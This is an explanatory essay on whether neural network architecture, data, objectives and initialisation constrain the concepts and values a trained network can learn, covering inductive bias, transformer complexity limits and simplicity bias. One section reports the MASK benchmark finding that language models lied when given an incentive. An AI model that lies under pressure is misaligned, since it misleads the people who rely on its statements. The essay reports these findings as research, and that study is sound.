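# Does architecture constrain what concepts and values a trained network can hold?

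## Architecture, data, objectives, concepts and values defined

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose a design, supply examples, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good enough, rather than writing out the network's behaviour by hand. Networks built this way recognise objects in photographs, steer game characters and write text. Researchers routinely say that they have concepts such as "face" or "dog", and some also say that language models, the networks that produce text, have values such as honesty.

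It is less clear where these concepts and values come from. They could come from the architecture, the training data, the objective, or even the random initial weights. Neuroscientists face a similar question about how much of human thought depends on inborn circuitry and how much on experience. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that it would help in practice to know which learning processes are biased towards the patterns in human cognition, and towards human values in particular.

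The claim that architecture constrains concepts can mean that a design rules a concept out, or only that it makes the concept harder to acquire. On either reading, the claim doesn't establish what a system that has the concept will care about.

### A small network and how it learns

Take a network that sorts pictures into class A and class B. To keep the arithmetic visible, suppose each picture reaches it as two numbers: *c* for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and *s* for shape (+1 for a circle, −1 for a square). The network has one internal unit, with activity

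*h* = *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*s*

and it answers A when *h* is positive and B when *h* is negative. The adjustable numbers *w*₁ and *w*₂ are its weights. A large language model has billions of them, but the vocabulary for describing it is the same.

The **architecture** is the design fixed before anyone sets the weights: the kinds of layers, the connections and the size. In the example here, it is two inputs feeding one unit that adds them. Two designs for images come up often in the research. Convolutional networks slide the same small detectors across the whole picture, and vision transformers cut the picture into patches and process each patch using information from all the others.

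The **initialisation** is the weights' values when training starts, usually small random numbers. In this example, *w*₁ = 0.1 and *w*₂ = 0.3. The **training data** are the examples, here a red circle with the label A and a blue square with the label B. The **objective** is the quantity that training raises or lowers. For this network, it is the average squared gap between *h* and a target, which is +1 for class A and −1 for class B. For a language model, it is at first the error in predicting the next piece of text, and for a game-playing agent, it is reward.

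Training then repeatedly calculates how the error would change if each weight went up slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. At the start, the red circle gives *h* = 0.4 and the blue square gives −0.4, both 0.6 short of target. Raising either weight reduces the error equally, so both rise by the same amount until they add up to 1, at 0.4 and 0.6.

A **representation** is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a network or brain. In this network it is a single number, which is 1 for a red circle after training, while in a large network it is thousands of numbers in every layer.

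### Concepts and the disjunction problem

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three senses of "representation". In the loosest, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. In a stricter sense, the information must bear on the system's goals and be in a format that a later stage could read. In the strictest, the system must actually use the information. Correlation alone cannot establish this, and the best evidence comes from intervention. For example, electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area, a patch of the brain that responds strongly to faces, produces face-like percepts, and damage there impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

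A **concept** is an internal distinction that a system applies to new cases and uses in further processing. A network that has memorized the answers for a thousand horse photographs but fails on the next one has no concept of a horse. A network also lacks the concept if one of its units tracks horses perfectly but nothing downstream depends on that unit.

A unit that fires for horses, and also for cows at dusk, might represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow at dusk" and never be wrong. Deciding between these interpretations is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a fox that someone mistakes for a dog in poor light. If a mental state means whatever causes it, then this state means "dog or fox", because foxes are among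 its causes, and the person has not made a mistake.

One reply is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as daylight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems with this reply. In daylight, the image on the retina causes the state as surely as the dog does. The content might also be "dog in good light" rather than "dog". And even if the state means "dog" in daylight, we still need to explain why it keeps that meaning after dark.

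A more promising reply is that a state's content depends on its function in the larger system, including what later stages do with it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reviews theories of this kind. Older versions traced that function to evolution, which would leave artificial networks with no content. A later version by the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to arise from learning and feedback.

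The functional definition can separate two cases in which the horse detector fires identically. If the detector's signal makes a farm robot fetch a saddle, then at dusk the robot tries to saddle a cow and fails, so "horse" is the sensible reading of what the detector was for. If the signal instead triggers a brake that must stop a tractor for any large animal, nothing goes wrong when a cow sets it off, and the wider reading fits better.

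The network's training history does not always settle which reading is correct. If no cow at dusk ever appeared in training, the network never succeeded or failed on one, so its history fits both readings equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no commonly agreed solution to the general problem. Philosophers also disagree on whether a representation must be capable of error. Harding's 2023 criteria for language models include conditions on both use and misrepresentation, whereas *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits misrepresentation from its criteria. The definition of a concept above requires only generalisation and use, which experimenters can test without resolving that dispute.

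### Values, and knowledge of values

A **value** is a stable disposition to prefer some outcomes or acts to others. In both people and machines, this differs from knowing what others prefer. A language model may know enough about honesty to define it correctly, spot a lie in a story and predict what an honest witness would say. It shows that it values honesty when it tells the truth despite pressure not to.

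In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured language models' accuracy and honesty separately. They asked each model neutral questions to find out what it took to be true, then raised the same matter in a situation that gave it an incentive to state something else, such as drafting a press statement. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer, and a neutral answer as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

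Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but separating the two measurements is still useful. The test is limited as a measure of values. The intent to deceive is built into the scenarios instead of being checked, and a model that lies under pressure may be following a competing disposition to do what the prompt asks. A low score therefore shows that something outweighed honesty, but doesn't establish that the model lacked it.

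### Three strengths of constraint

An architecture constrains a concept most strongly by excluding it. A **hard limit** is a function that no setting of the weights can compute. For example, the small network's values of *h* for a red circle and a blue square are always exact opposites, so no weights can put the two in the same class. AISafety.info gives another example, a learner that records someone's energy level over several days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines forever. With enough data it can become arbitrarily accurate between the points, but beyond them its curve keeps rising or falling, and no amount of data will make it follow a daily cycle. Real networks also have formal limits, though usually subtler ones.

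A much weaker claim is that an architecture favours one concept over another. In this case, some setting of the weights would represent each concept, both concepts fit the data, and training ends at one of them. **Inductive bias** is whatever, apart from the data, makes a learner settle on one rule rather than another that fits equally well. Architecture is one of several sources of inductive bias.

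An architecture can also increase the amount of data a network needs to learn a concept. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) found that the best-matching networks came close to the human pattern of judgements about four-sided figures, but had trained on as many as two billion images, orders of magnitude more visual information than a person takes in while growing up. They note that infants start with considerable biases for efficient perception and extract structure from very little data.

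The concepts a network disfavours are often also harder for it to learn. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid artificial textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object. In one training condition, the texture matched the object's class three times in four, so only the object predicted the class perfectly. When texture and object disagreed in the test, networks trained from scratch still classified by texture in 75% of cases and by object in 9%. In another condition, where the texture matched no more often than chance, the networks classified only 31% of the objects correctly. They evidently learned the objects more slowly than the textures.

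### Attributing a result to one factor

To show that the architecture causes a result, an experimenter has to vary the architecture while keeping the data, objective and initialisation procedure fixed, and see whether the result changes. The same goes for each of the other factors.

Some studies vary the architecture, the data or the objective. Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, trained three kinds of architecture from scratch on biological images and compared what they learned. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, varied the data by training one vision transformer design separately on ten million everyday photographs, ten million satellite images and ten million microscope images of cells, for the same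 number of steps. For the objective, *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used a family of networks with the same architecture, data and optimisation method but different tasks.

Training networks from scratch is expensive, so many researchers compare models that somebody else has already trained. These models differ in many ways at once. Across all the models that Pajot and colleagues compared, for example, vision transformers matched human judgements somewhat better than convolutional networks did. When they compared the transformers with only one modern convolutional family, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the first result reflected the models' age as much as their design. Model size was also correlated with quantity of data, because few people train a huge network on a small dataset,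 and training method was correlated with quantity of data even more strongly.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* compares 19 already trained networks that have different architectures but learned the same classification task, then nine networks with the same architecture, each trained on a different task. Selecting networks this way removes the largest confound from each comparison, although smaller differences in training can remain.

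### The red square

The small network described earlier was trained only on red circles (class A) and blue squares (class B), and is now tested on a red square. The rules "red things are A" and "circles are A" fit the training data equally well but classify the red square differently, so something other than the training data must determine which class the network picks.

With the weights at 0.4 and 0.6, the red square gives *h* = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the answer is B. Shape determines the answer only because its weight happened to start higher. The table starts from that baseline and changes one factor at a time.

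| Change | Weights after training (colour, shape) | *h* for the red square | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, 0.6 | −0.2 | B |
| Initialisation: start at 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | +0.2 | A |
| Architecture: double the colour input | 0.3, 0.4 | +0.2 | A |
| Objective: add a penalty on the shape weight | 1, 0 | +1 | A |
| Data: add a red square with the label A | 1, 0 | +1 | A |

Changing any one factor alone can flip the answer, so asking which factor decided it makes little sense without specifying a comparison. The factors also interact. Once the data include a labelled red square, the starting weights and the doubled input no longer affect the answer.

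Large networks were less sensitive to their starting weights in one well-controlled case. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) generated simple pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested on pictures that broke this link. They trained a plain layered network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with ten initialisations each. All three architectures favoured colour by a wide margin. Scimeca and colleagues concluded that the preference comes from the nature of the cues rather than from the architecture, and they explain it by a general bias towards simple rules. However, all three architectures receive colour directly as pixel values, so the experiment cannot rule out an influence they share.

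Changing the training data can make a network rely on shape instead of texture, but later training can undo the effect. In another of their experiments, Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on shapes whose textures almost perfectly predicted the answer, and it got only 6% right when texture and shape conflicted. A small transformer got 4%. Training the convolutional network first on shapes with random textures raised its score to 81%. But in the experiment with photographs, one further pass through pictures whose textures reliably predicted the answer cut the score of the best-prepared networks from 31% to 5%.

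The same ambiguity can affect a goal. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a red line and a yellow gem to test whether they would follow colour or shape. Most of the 100 agents went for the gem. When the line was green instead, many went for the line and others for the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The seed determined both the training mazes and the starting weights, so the result does not isolate the effect of initialisation. The agents had apparently learned a rule the experimenters had not considered. Screens make yellow by combining red and green light, and the agents seemed to detect the line through one of those two channels.

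These tests can also mislead when one cue is easier to see. In the original version of the maze, shrinking the picture for the agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, a flaw that Ramanauskas and Şimşek corrected. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a similar problem in the standard test of shape against texture, which gives an object the surface of a different one. In some of its pictures, even people cannot make out the shape. They also object to the test's score, the share of correct answers that follow shape, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

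## What an architecture cannot represent or compute

The small network above could not put red circles and blue squares in the same class, because its outputs for the two are always exact opposites. A layer of two units between the inputs and the output removes this limit. Suppose each of these units leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, an operation called ReLU, and the network computes

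*h* = ReLU(*c* + *s*) + ReLU(−*c* − *s*) − 1

A red circle gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 and a blue square gives 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, while a red square and a blue circle each give −1.

### Universal approximation

George Cybenko in 1989 and Kurt Hornik in 1991 proved a far more general result of this kind, the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε, however small. Then some network with a single layer of *N* internal units stays within that margin over the whole range:

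|*f*(*x*) − Σ *a*ᵢ σ(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)| < ε

Here σ is each unit's response curve, and the sum runs over the *N* units. Cybenko's proof covered S-shaped curves, and Hornik's covered a much wider family. Later proofs cover almost any curve that is not a polynomial, including ReLU.

The theorem puts no useful bound on *N*. An architecture has a definite size, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any single architecture, and the size needed can be enormous. With one input number, a layer of *N* ReLU units can produce a line with at most *N* bends, so a sawtooth with a million straight segments takes about a million units. A deeper network can do this with far fewer units. The two-unit layer 2ReLU(*x*) − 4ReLU(*x* − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and feeding its output into another copy doubles the number of segments. Twenty copies in sequence, with forty units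 in all, produce more than a million segments.

Training may also fail to find the good weights that the theorem guarantees exist. If a ReLU unit starts with weights that make its output zero for every training example, slightly changing those weights has no effect on the error. Training therefore leaves them unchanged, even if other weights would make the unit useful.

### Symmetries built into a design

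Some architectures cannot compute certain functions, however large the network is. For example, no setting of the weights will make a convolutional network that ends in global pooling report which side of a picture a cat is on. Each detector produces one number for every position in the picture, and the pooling step replaces those numbers with their average or maximum. If the cat moves from left to right, the same numbers appear in different positions, so the average or maximum stays the same.

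The network can still represent some left-right relations. It can tell a "b" from a "d" because the left and right halves of a detector can differ, and it can learn "cat to the left of dog" if its detectors are wide enough to cover both animals.

In practice, the network gets some information about position from the borders, where engineers usually surround the picture with zeros. For example, suppose a detector runs along a single row of pixels and adds up the left neighbour, the pixel itself and twice the right neighbour. One bright pixel in the middle of the row contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to the detector's total across all positions. At the far left it contributes only 2, because the position that would have counted it as a right neighbour lies outside the picture, and at the far right it contributes 3. Later layers carry this difference inwards.

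Another exact exclusion concerns relations between two things. *Wittgenstein and ML*, a post on what a network's design takes for granted, uses the example of a network that judges from two photographs whether two children are siblings. Write the photographs as lists of numbers *x* and *y*, and let the score be

*x*ᵀ*Ay* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ

where *A* is a square table of weights. If *A* is symmetric, meaning that *A*ᵢⱼ = *A*ⱼᵢ, then swapping the two children never changes the score. That suits "sibling of", but it rules out "parent of". Suppose Ann's photograph is (1, 0) and Bea's is (0, 1). The score for "Ann is the parent of Bea" is then *A*₁₂ and the score for "Bea is the parent of Ann" is *A*₂₁, so a network with a symmetric *A* must accept both claims or reject both.

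A network can have a symmetric *A* for two reasons. The designer may leave all the entries free, in which case training on siblings makes *A* symmetric, or nearly so, because siblinghood is symmetric. Or the designer may store only the upper half of the table and use each entry twice. Both networks can give the same answers about siblings, and as the post points out, you can't tell them apart from their behaviour alone. Training them further on examples of parents and children does distinguish them, because the first network can learn different values for *A*₁₂ and *A*₂₁, while the second stores only one number for both.

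A built-in symmetry restricts only the component that has it. Suppose an earlier layer doubles the length of each list, putting the first person's numbers in the first half and the second person's in the second half, with zeros elsewhere. A symmetric table with twice as many rows and columns can then hold any table *M* in its upper right corner and the mirror image of *M* in its lower left. It gives the score *x*ᵀ*My*, so it can represent any relation that an unrestricted table could. To exclude "parent of" from the whole network, the designer has to preserve the symmetry from the input to the output. Large language models have few constraints of that kind, and their best-known formal limit comes from their fixed number of layers.

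### One pass through a transformer

A transformer for text receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a step called attention computes a weighted average of information from other positions for every position, and each position then processes its result separately. All positions do this at the same time, and the number of layers does not depend on the length of the text.

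Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a network can compute only functions in the class TC⁰. They assumed that its internal numbers have roughly log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of bits.

TC⁰ is a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. The circuits consist of threshold gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if there is a circuit for every input length *n* such that

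- the longest chain of gates from input to output has the same length for every *n*, and
- the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Merrill and Sabharwal's version also requires that one program with very little memory can print the circuit for each *n*. The result follows from the design because threshold gates can average *n* short numbers in a constant number of steps, and a fixed number of layers keeps the total constant.

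*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the bound to far more bits of precision than anyone could use in practice. With fewer bits, the limit tightens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that if the number of bits does not grow with the input's length, the network falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits cannot determine whether most of their inputs are 1.

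### Tracking five cups

In a state-tracking problem, the answer depends on a situation that every new item in the input changes. An example is working out where each of five different cups in a row ends up after a long list of moves, each of which rearranges them.

Some state tracking is easy for a transformer. If a light switch starts in the off position and the input records each flip, the network only has to count the flips and check whether the total is odd, which threshold gates can do. Counting isn't enough for the cups because the order of the swaps matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. For up to four cups, mathematicians know cleverer shortcuts that still need only constant depth, but nobody knows one for five. *M²RNN* (2026), which proposes a new recurrent architecture, lists following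 a chess game and evaluating a computer program among the practical tasks that are at least as hard as tracking five cups.

The same paper describes these tasks as strictly outside what transformers can express, but that depends on an unproved assumption. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and allows circuit depth to grow in proportion to log *n*. A one-pass transformer fails on it for long enough inputs only if the two classes differ. Merrill and Sabharwal state such conditions explicitly. Their claim that transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations assumes that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. For logical satisfiability, the problem of whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true, they assume that TC⁰ differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

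Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question of whether TC⁰ equals P as open in August 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Because TC⁰ is contained in P, a proof of P ≠ NP would settle the satisfiability case, but it would leave the cups case open.

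Most specialists expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but a similar expectation failed in 2026, when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long satisfiability must take to solve. After the refutation, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. The proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%.

Transformers cannot compute at least one function, the permanent, and showing this requires no unproved assumption. The permanent is computed from a table by taking every possible choice of one entry from each row and column, multiplying the entries in each choice, and adding up the products. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent lies outside a slightly narrower version of TC⁰, and Chiang's bound places transformers in that narrower version.

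Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that their limits apply only to large enough inputs, which for the cups can mean very long sequences of moves. A network can merge neighbouring moves into pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,024 moves to one in ten rounds and a million moves in about twenty. If each layer performs one round, a transformer with twenty layers has enough depth for a million moves. When a real model with many more layers loses track after fifty moves, training may have failed to find the right weights, and the limit in the TC⁰ theorem is probably not the reason.

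### What written steps add

The theorem covers a single pass, in which the transformer reads the input and answers at once. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Current language models do this routinely when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering.

For the cups, the model can write down the new arrangement after every move. Each line then depends only on the previous line and one move, so producing it takes a small, fixed amount of work. The text serves as memory, and the number of sequential steps grows with the input while the number of layers stays the same.

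Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the theorems on how much this helps. The results below are for an input of *n* tokens and numbers with about log *n* bits.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* | Only functions in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Everything computable in time proportional to *n*, and nothing that needs more than about *n*² |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
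| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

A few steps therefore add nothing in this sense, because a model that writes ten lines for a thousand moves is still within TC⁰. The proofs for larger numbers of steps show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. To recover the symbol under the machine's head, it adds up the past head movements to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

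The two middle rows assume an idealised attention that averages only the positions with the highest scores. A 2026 theorem by Jiang, Hahn, Zetzsche and Lin shows that the last row also holds for the softmax attention of real models. Like universal approximation, all these results concern which weights exist, so a trained model may still write steps that are wrong or useless.

### Recurrent and state-space models

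A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, so it performs *n* updates in sequence for *n* tokens. To track five cups as they are shuffled, the state only needs to record which of the 120 possible arrangements is current. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports that single-layer recurrent networks easily learn a version of this task.

State-space models also carry a state forward, but the common versions restrict the update so that computers can process the whole sequence in parallel. The new state is the old one multiplied by a table of numbers, plus a contribution from the current token. In some models the table is the same for every token. In others, such as Mamba, it varies but is diagonal. Diagonal tables give the same product in any order, but the result of the cups' moves depends on their order. *The Illusion of State* proves that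 these models are confined to TC⁰, like transformers, despite their resemblance to recurrent networks. It also shows that a version whose table depends more freely on the input can express and learn the five-cup problem.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Giving up that parallelism would remove what makes training on huge datasets practical, so some newer designs seek a compromise between parallelism and computational power. *Rational Transductors* (2026) adds a state that the network updates by multiplying unrestricted tables. These multiplications can be merged in pairs, as in the cups example, so the required depth grows only with log *n*.

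A recurrent network with a state of *m* bits can be in only 2ᵐ different states, so it cannot repeat back every possible list of more than *m* bits. A transformer can look back at the list itself instead of relying on a fixed-size state.

### From computations to concepts and values

To argue from these theorems that language models cannot hold a particular human concept, one must show that the concept requires a function outside TC⁰ and that the model has to apply it in a single pass. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) states both conditions for the problem of inferring what a student has mastered when some skills depend on others.

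A model that can reason in writing before it answers is not limited to a single pass. The limit does apply to snap judgements, but people's snap judgements also involve few sequential steps. Neurons take several milliseconds to respond, so someone who recognises a face within half a second has time for perhaps a hundred steps in a row.

No one appears to have shown that an ordinary human concept is out of reach for cases of the length that people handle at a glance. The theorem about TC⁰ limits the length of the cases that a system can settle in one pass. For example, if five families keep exchanging houses, working out who owns which house is the five-cup problem again, so on the usual assumption no one-pass transformer can do it for records of every length. "Ancestor" raises a similar difficulty, because applying it requires following a chain of parents through the records. But people also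 lose track of long chains unless they write things down, and nobody concludes from this that they lack the concept of ownership.

The argument is even weaker for values. Much of what people describe as weighing reasons is easy for these circuits, since adding up considerations and comparing the total with a threshold is close to what a single gate does. More importantly, a limit on computation can't rule out a value without also ruling out its opposite. If a network can score statements by how honest they are and choose the highest, reversing the sign of its final weights makes it choose the most dishonest. The two networks have the same architecture, and their computations are equally difficult.

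A hard limit can remove a value only by removing the distinction the value depends on, which also removes the opposite value. If a system scores payments between two people with the symmetric table described earlier, and the symmetry holds throughout, it cannot favour payments from Ann to Bea over payments from Bea to Ann. This is a kind of built-in impartiality. For the same reason, the system cannot prefer that the borrower repay the lender. *Wittgenstein and ML* offers the rough guess that moving beliefs from the learned weights into the architecture would make AI systems safer and less capable. In this case, the symmetry that makes the system impartial also prevents it from having the concept of a debt.

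## What an architecture makes easier to learn

Formal limits exclude few of the concepts people use, so an architecture's main influence must be on which rules are easy to learn. Every learner needs some bias of this kind, because data alone never determine how to treat a case the learner hasn't seen.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose a learner has to sort objects into classes A and B, and each object is described by seven yes-or-no features. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible objects and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) ways to assign them to classes. After the learner has seen the correct classes of 64 objects, 2⁶⁴ assignments (about 18 billion billion) still fit what it has seen. For each unseen object, exactly half of those assignments put it in A and half in B.

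In the 1990s, Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved general versions of this argument, known as no-free-lunch theorems. Every learner performs at chance on unseen cases when its results are averaged over all possible assignments, so a learner that beats chance on some assignments must do worse than chance on others.

This average weights every assignment equally, and almost all assignments are as patternless as a series of coin tosses. Real problems usually have some pattern, so a learner whose bias suits that pattern can do much better than chance.

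### The prior over functions

One way to measure a network's bias is to set its weights at random, without any training, and see which function it computes. The prior P(*f*) is the probability that random weights give the function *f*:

P(*f*) = ∫ **1**[the network with weights θ computes *f*] *p*(θ) dθ

Here *p*(θ) is the distribution the weights are drawn from, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

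Suppose each weight in the one-unit network that adds colour and shape is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Whichever weight is larger in size determines the answer, so the rules "red is A", "blue is A", "circles are A" and "squares are A" each have probability 1/4. The other 12 ways to label the four pictures have probability zero, which is a hard limit. If the designer doubles the colour input, shape wins only when its weight is more than twice the size of the colour weight, which happens a quarter of the time. Each colour rule then has probability 3/8 and each shape rule 1/8, so the new architecture favours colour by 3 to 1 without excluding shape.

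Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimated P(*f*) for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). They drew the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times and wrote each resulting function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one digit for each possible input. They measured each function's complexity *K* by how well a standard compression method could shorten its string. A string of 128 zeros is very simple by this measure, and a typical random string is complex.

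Random weights gave simple functions far more often than complex ones. The probabilities stayed below a bound of the form

P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had reported this pattern in 2018 for networks of ReLU units. Researchers call this tendency a simplicity bias. Even in a version that Mingard and colleagues had deliberately made less biased, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

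The bias has to be this strong because there are so many complex functions. Each extra unit of complexity *K* roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each function, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. Suppose the bias were 10% weaker, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−0.9*K*). The network would then be about 2⁸ = 256 times as likely to compute a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 40.

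In networks of tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, the simplicity bias weakens as the spread of the random starting weights increases. Mingard and colleagues used this to test whether the bias helps with learning, training strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. When the correct function was simple, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors on the other 64 inputs than the weakly biased ones. When it was very complex, both did poorly. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. Networks trained on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs also got worse as the spread of their starting weights increased.

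The strongly and weakly biased networks in this experiment had the same architecture, so P(*f*) depends on how the starting weights are drawn as well as on the architecture. For ReLU networks, the spread of those weights barely matters, and the architecture accounts for more of the bias.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be by multiplying the prior by a measure of fit to the data. Their predictions were close, which suggests that the training procedure itself added little bias in these small networks. It could still add more in other settings, and their method does not explain why one successful architecture outperforms another.

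### Which components produce the simplicity bias

Not all neural networks have the simplicity bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how rapidly the outputs of networks with random weights varied across a grid of inputs. ReLU networks computed smooth, simple functions at any depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, the functions became much more complex as the networks got deeper or the weights larger.

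Other components also shift the bias:

- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lower the complexity.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, stops larger weights from raising the complexity.
- Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raises the complexity.
- Making the layers wider has no effect, although it increases the number of functions that the network can represent.

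Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards either slowly or rapidly varying functions. Training could adjust its weights as usual, but the network was practically useless because it had no bias towards simplicity.

These biases persist after training. In one task, networks had to add up a list of whole numbers, divide the sum by *M*, and decide whether the remainder was in the lower half of the possible remainders. The answer alternates more rapidly as the sum grows when *M* is smaller. ReLU networks solved the task for *M* = 10, but for *M* = 7 and *M* = 4 they learned the training examples perfectly and failed on new ones. Some networks with other response curves solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the signals.

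They also tested whether the complexity of the starting function was responsible. When they started a simplicity-biased network from weights that computed a complex function, training still did not lead to complex solutions. This suggests that the architecture causes the simplicity both before and after training.

For transformers, the evidence comes mainly from untrained models. Teney and colleagues used copies of the language model GPT-2 with random weights to generate 1,000 sequences, which were fairly repetitive. Changing the response curve of the model's units made the sequences more or less repetitive.

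In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for the best response curve on more than 20 datasets. For image classification, it found curves close to ReLU and its smooth variants, with little gain in accuracy. For data in tables, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, the new curves produced more complex functions and closed the gap between plain networks and decision trees, an older method. The usual simplicity bias therefore suits image classification but can be a handicap elsewhere.

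### How examples overturn a bias

A bias towards a rule can disappear after a few examples or survive any number of them. Suppose the prior favours rule A over rule B by 1000 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each new example multiplies these odds by the probability of the example under A divided by its probability under B. If each example is twice as probable under B, the odds for A after *n* examples are

1000 × (1/2)ⁿ

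After ten examples, the odds of A to B are 1000 to 1024, so B is slightly ahead. After twenty, B leads by about 1,049 to 1. An example favours B by 2 to 1 if, for instance, a third of all labels are wrong and the example's label agrees with B but not with A. If labels are never wrong, a single example on which the rules disagree is enough to decide between them.

Even if the prior odds against rule B are 10²⁵ to 1, 84 examples that each favour B by 2 to 1 make it the more likely rule. But if both rules give the same answer for every training example, the examples don't change the odds, so prior odds of 1000 to 1 are still 1000 to 1 after a billion examples.

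The number of examples that separate the rules therefore matters more than the size of the dataset. If only one example in a million separates A from B, the learner needs about ten million examples to reverse the odds. If a language model trains only on conversations in which the honest answer is also the one the user wants to hear, no number of those conversations will show whether it should be honest or agreeable.

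This arithmetic describes an ideal learner, and trained networks can fall short of it. In Park and colleagues' experiment with textured photographs, a quarter of the training pictures contradicted the texture rule, but the networks still relied mainly on texture.

### Texture and shape

Image networks' preference for texture over shape is another well-known bias that looked architectural. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer named one of the two objects, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose it about 22% of the time.

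Geirhos and colleagues trained a convolutional network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the object. The network then classified images by shape rather than texture about 81% of the time, even though its architecture builds answers from small local detectors, which might seem to favor texture.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the bias toward texture to data augmentation, which alters training pictures to add variety. A common method cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it, which often removes the object's outline but leaves plenty of its texture. Networks trained with gentler cropping and added blur, noise and colour changes usually classified pictures by shape. Architecture and training objective also affected the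 bias, but much less than augmentation did.

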